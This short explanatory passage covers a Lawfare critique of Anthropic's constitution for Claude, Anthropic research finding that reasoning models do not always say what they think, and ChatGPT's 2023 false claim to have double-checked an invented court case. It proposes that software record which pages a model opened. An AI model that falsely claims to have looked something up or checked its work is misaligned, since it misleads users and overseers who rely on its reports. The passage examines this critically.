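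An article in Lawfare criticises the constitution for inviting readers to think of Claude as having an inner ethical character. It cites Anthropic's research, which found that reasoning models "don't always say what they think". The model wrote the words "I looked this up" in the second answer about ibuprofen, so they could be false, like ChatGPT's claim in 2023 to have double-checked an invented court case. The software around the model records which pages the model opened, so companies could have that software label what was looked up instead of relying on the model's account.
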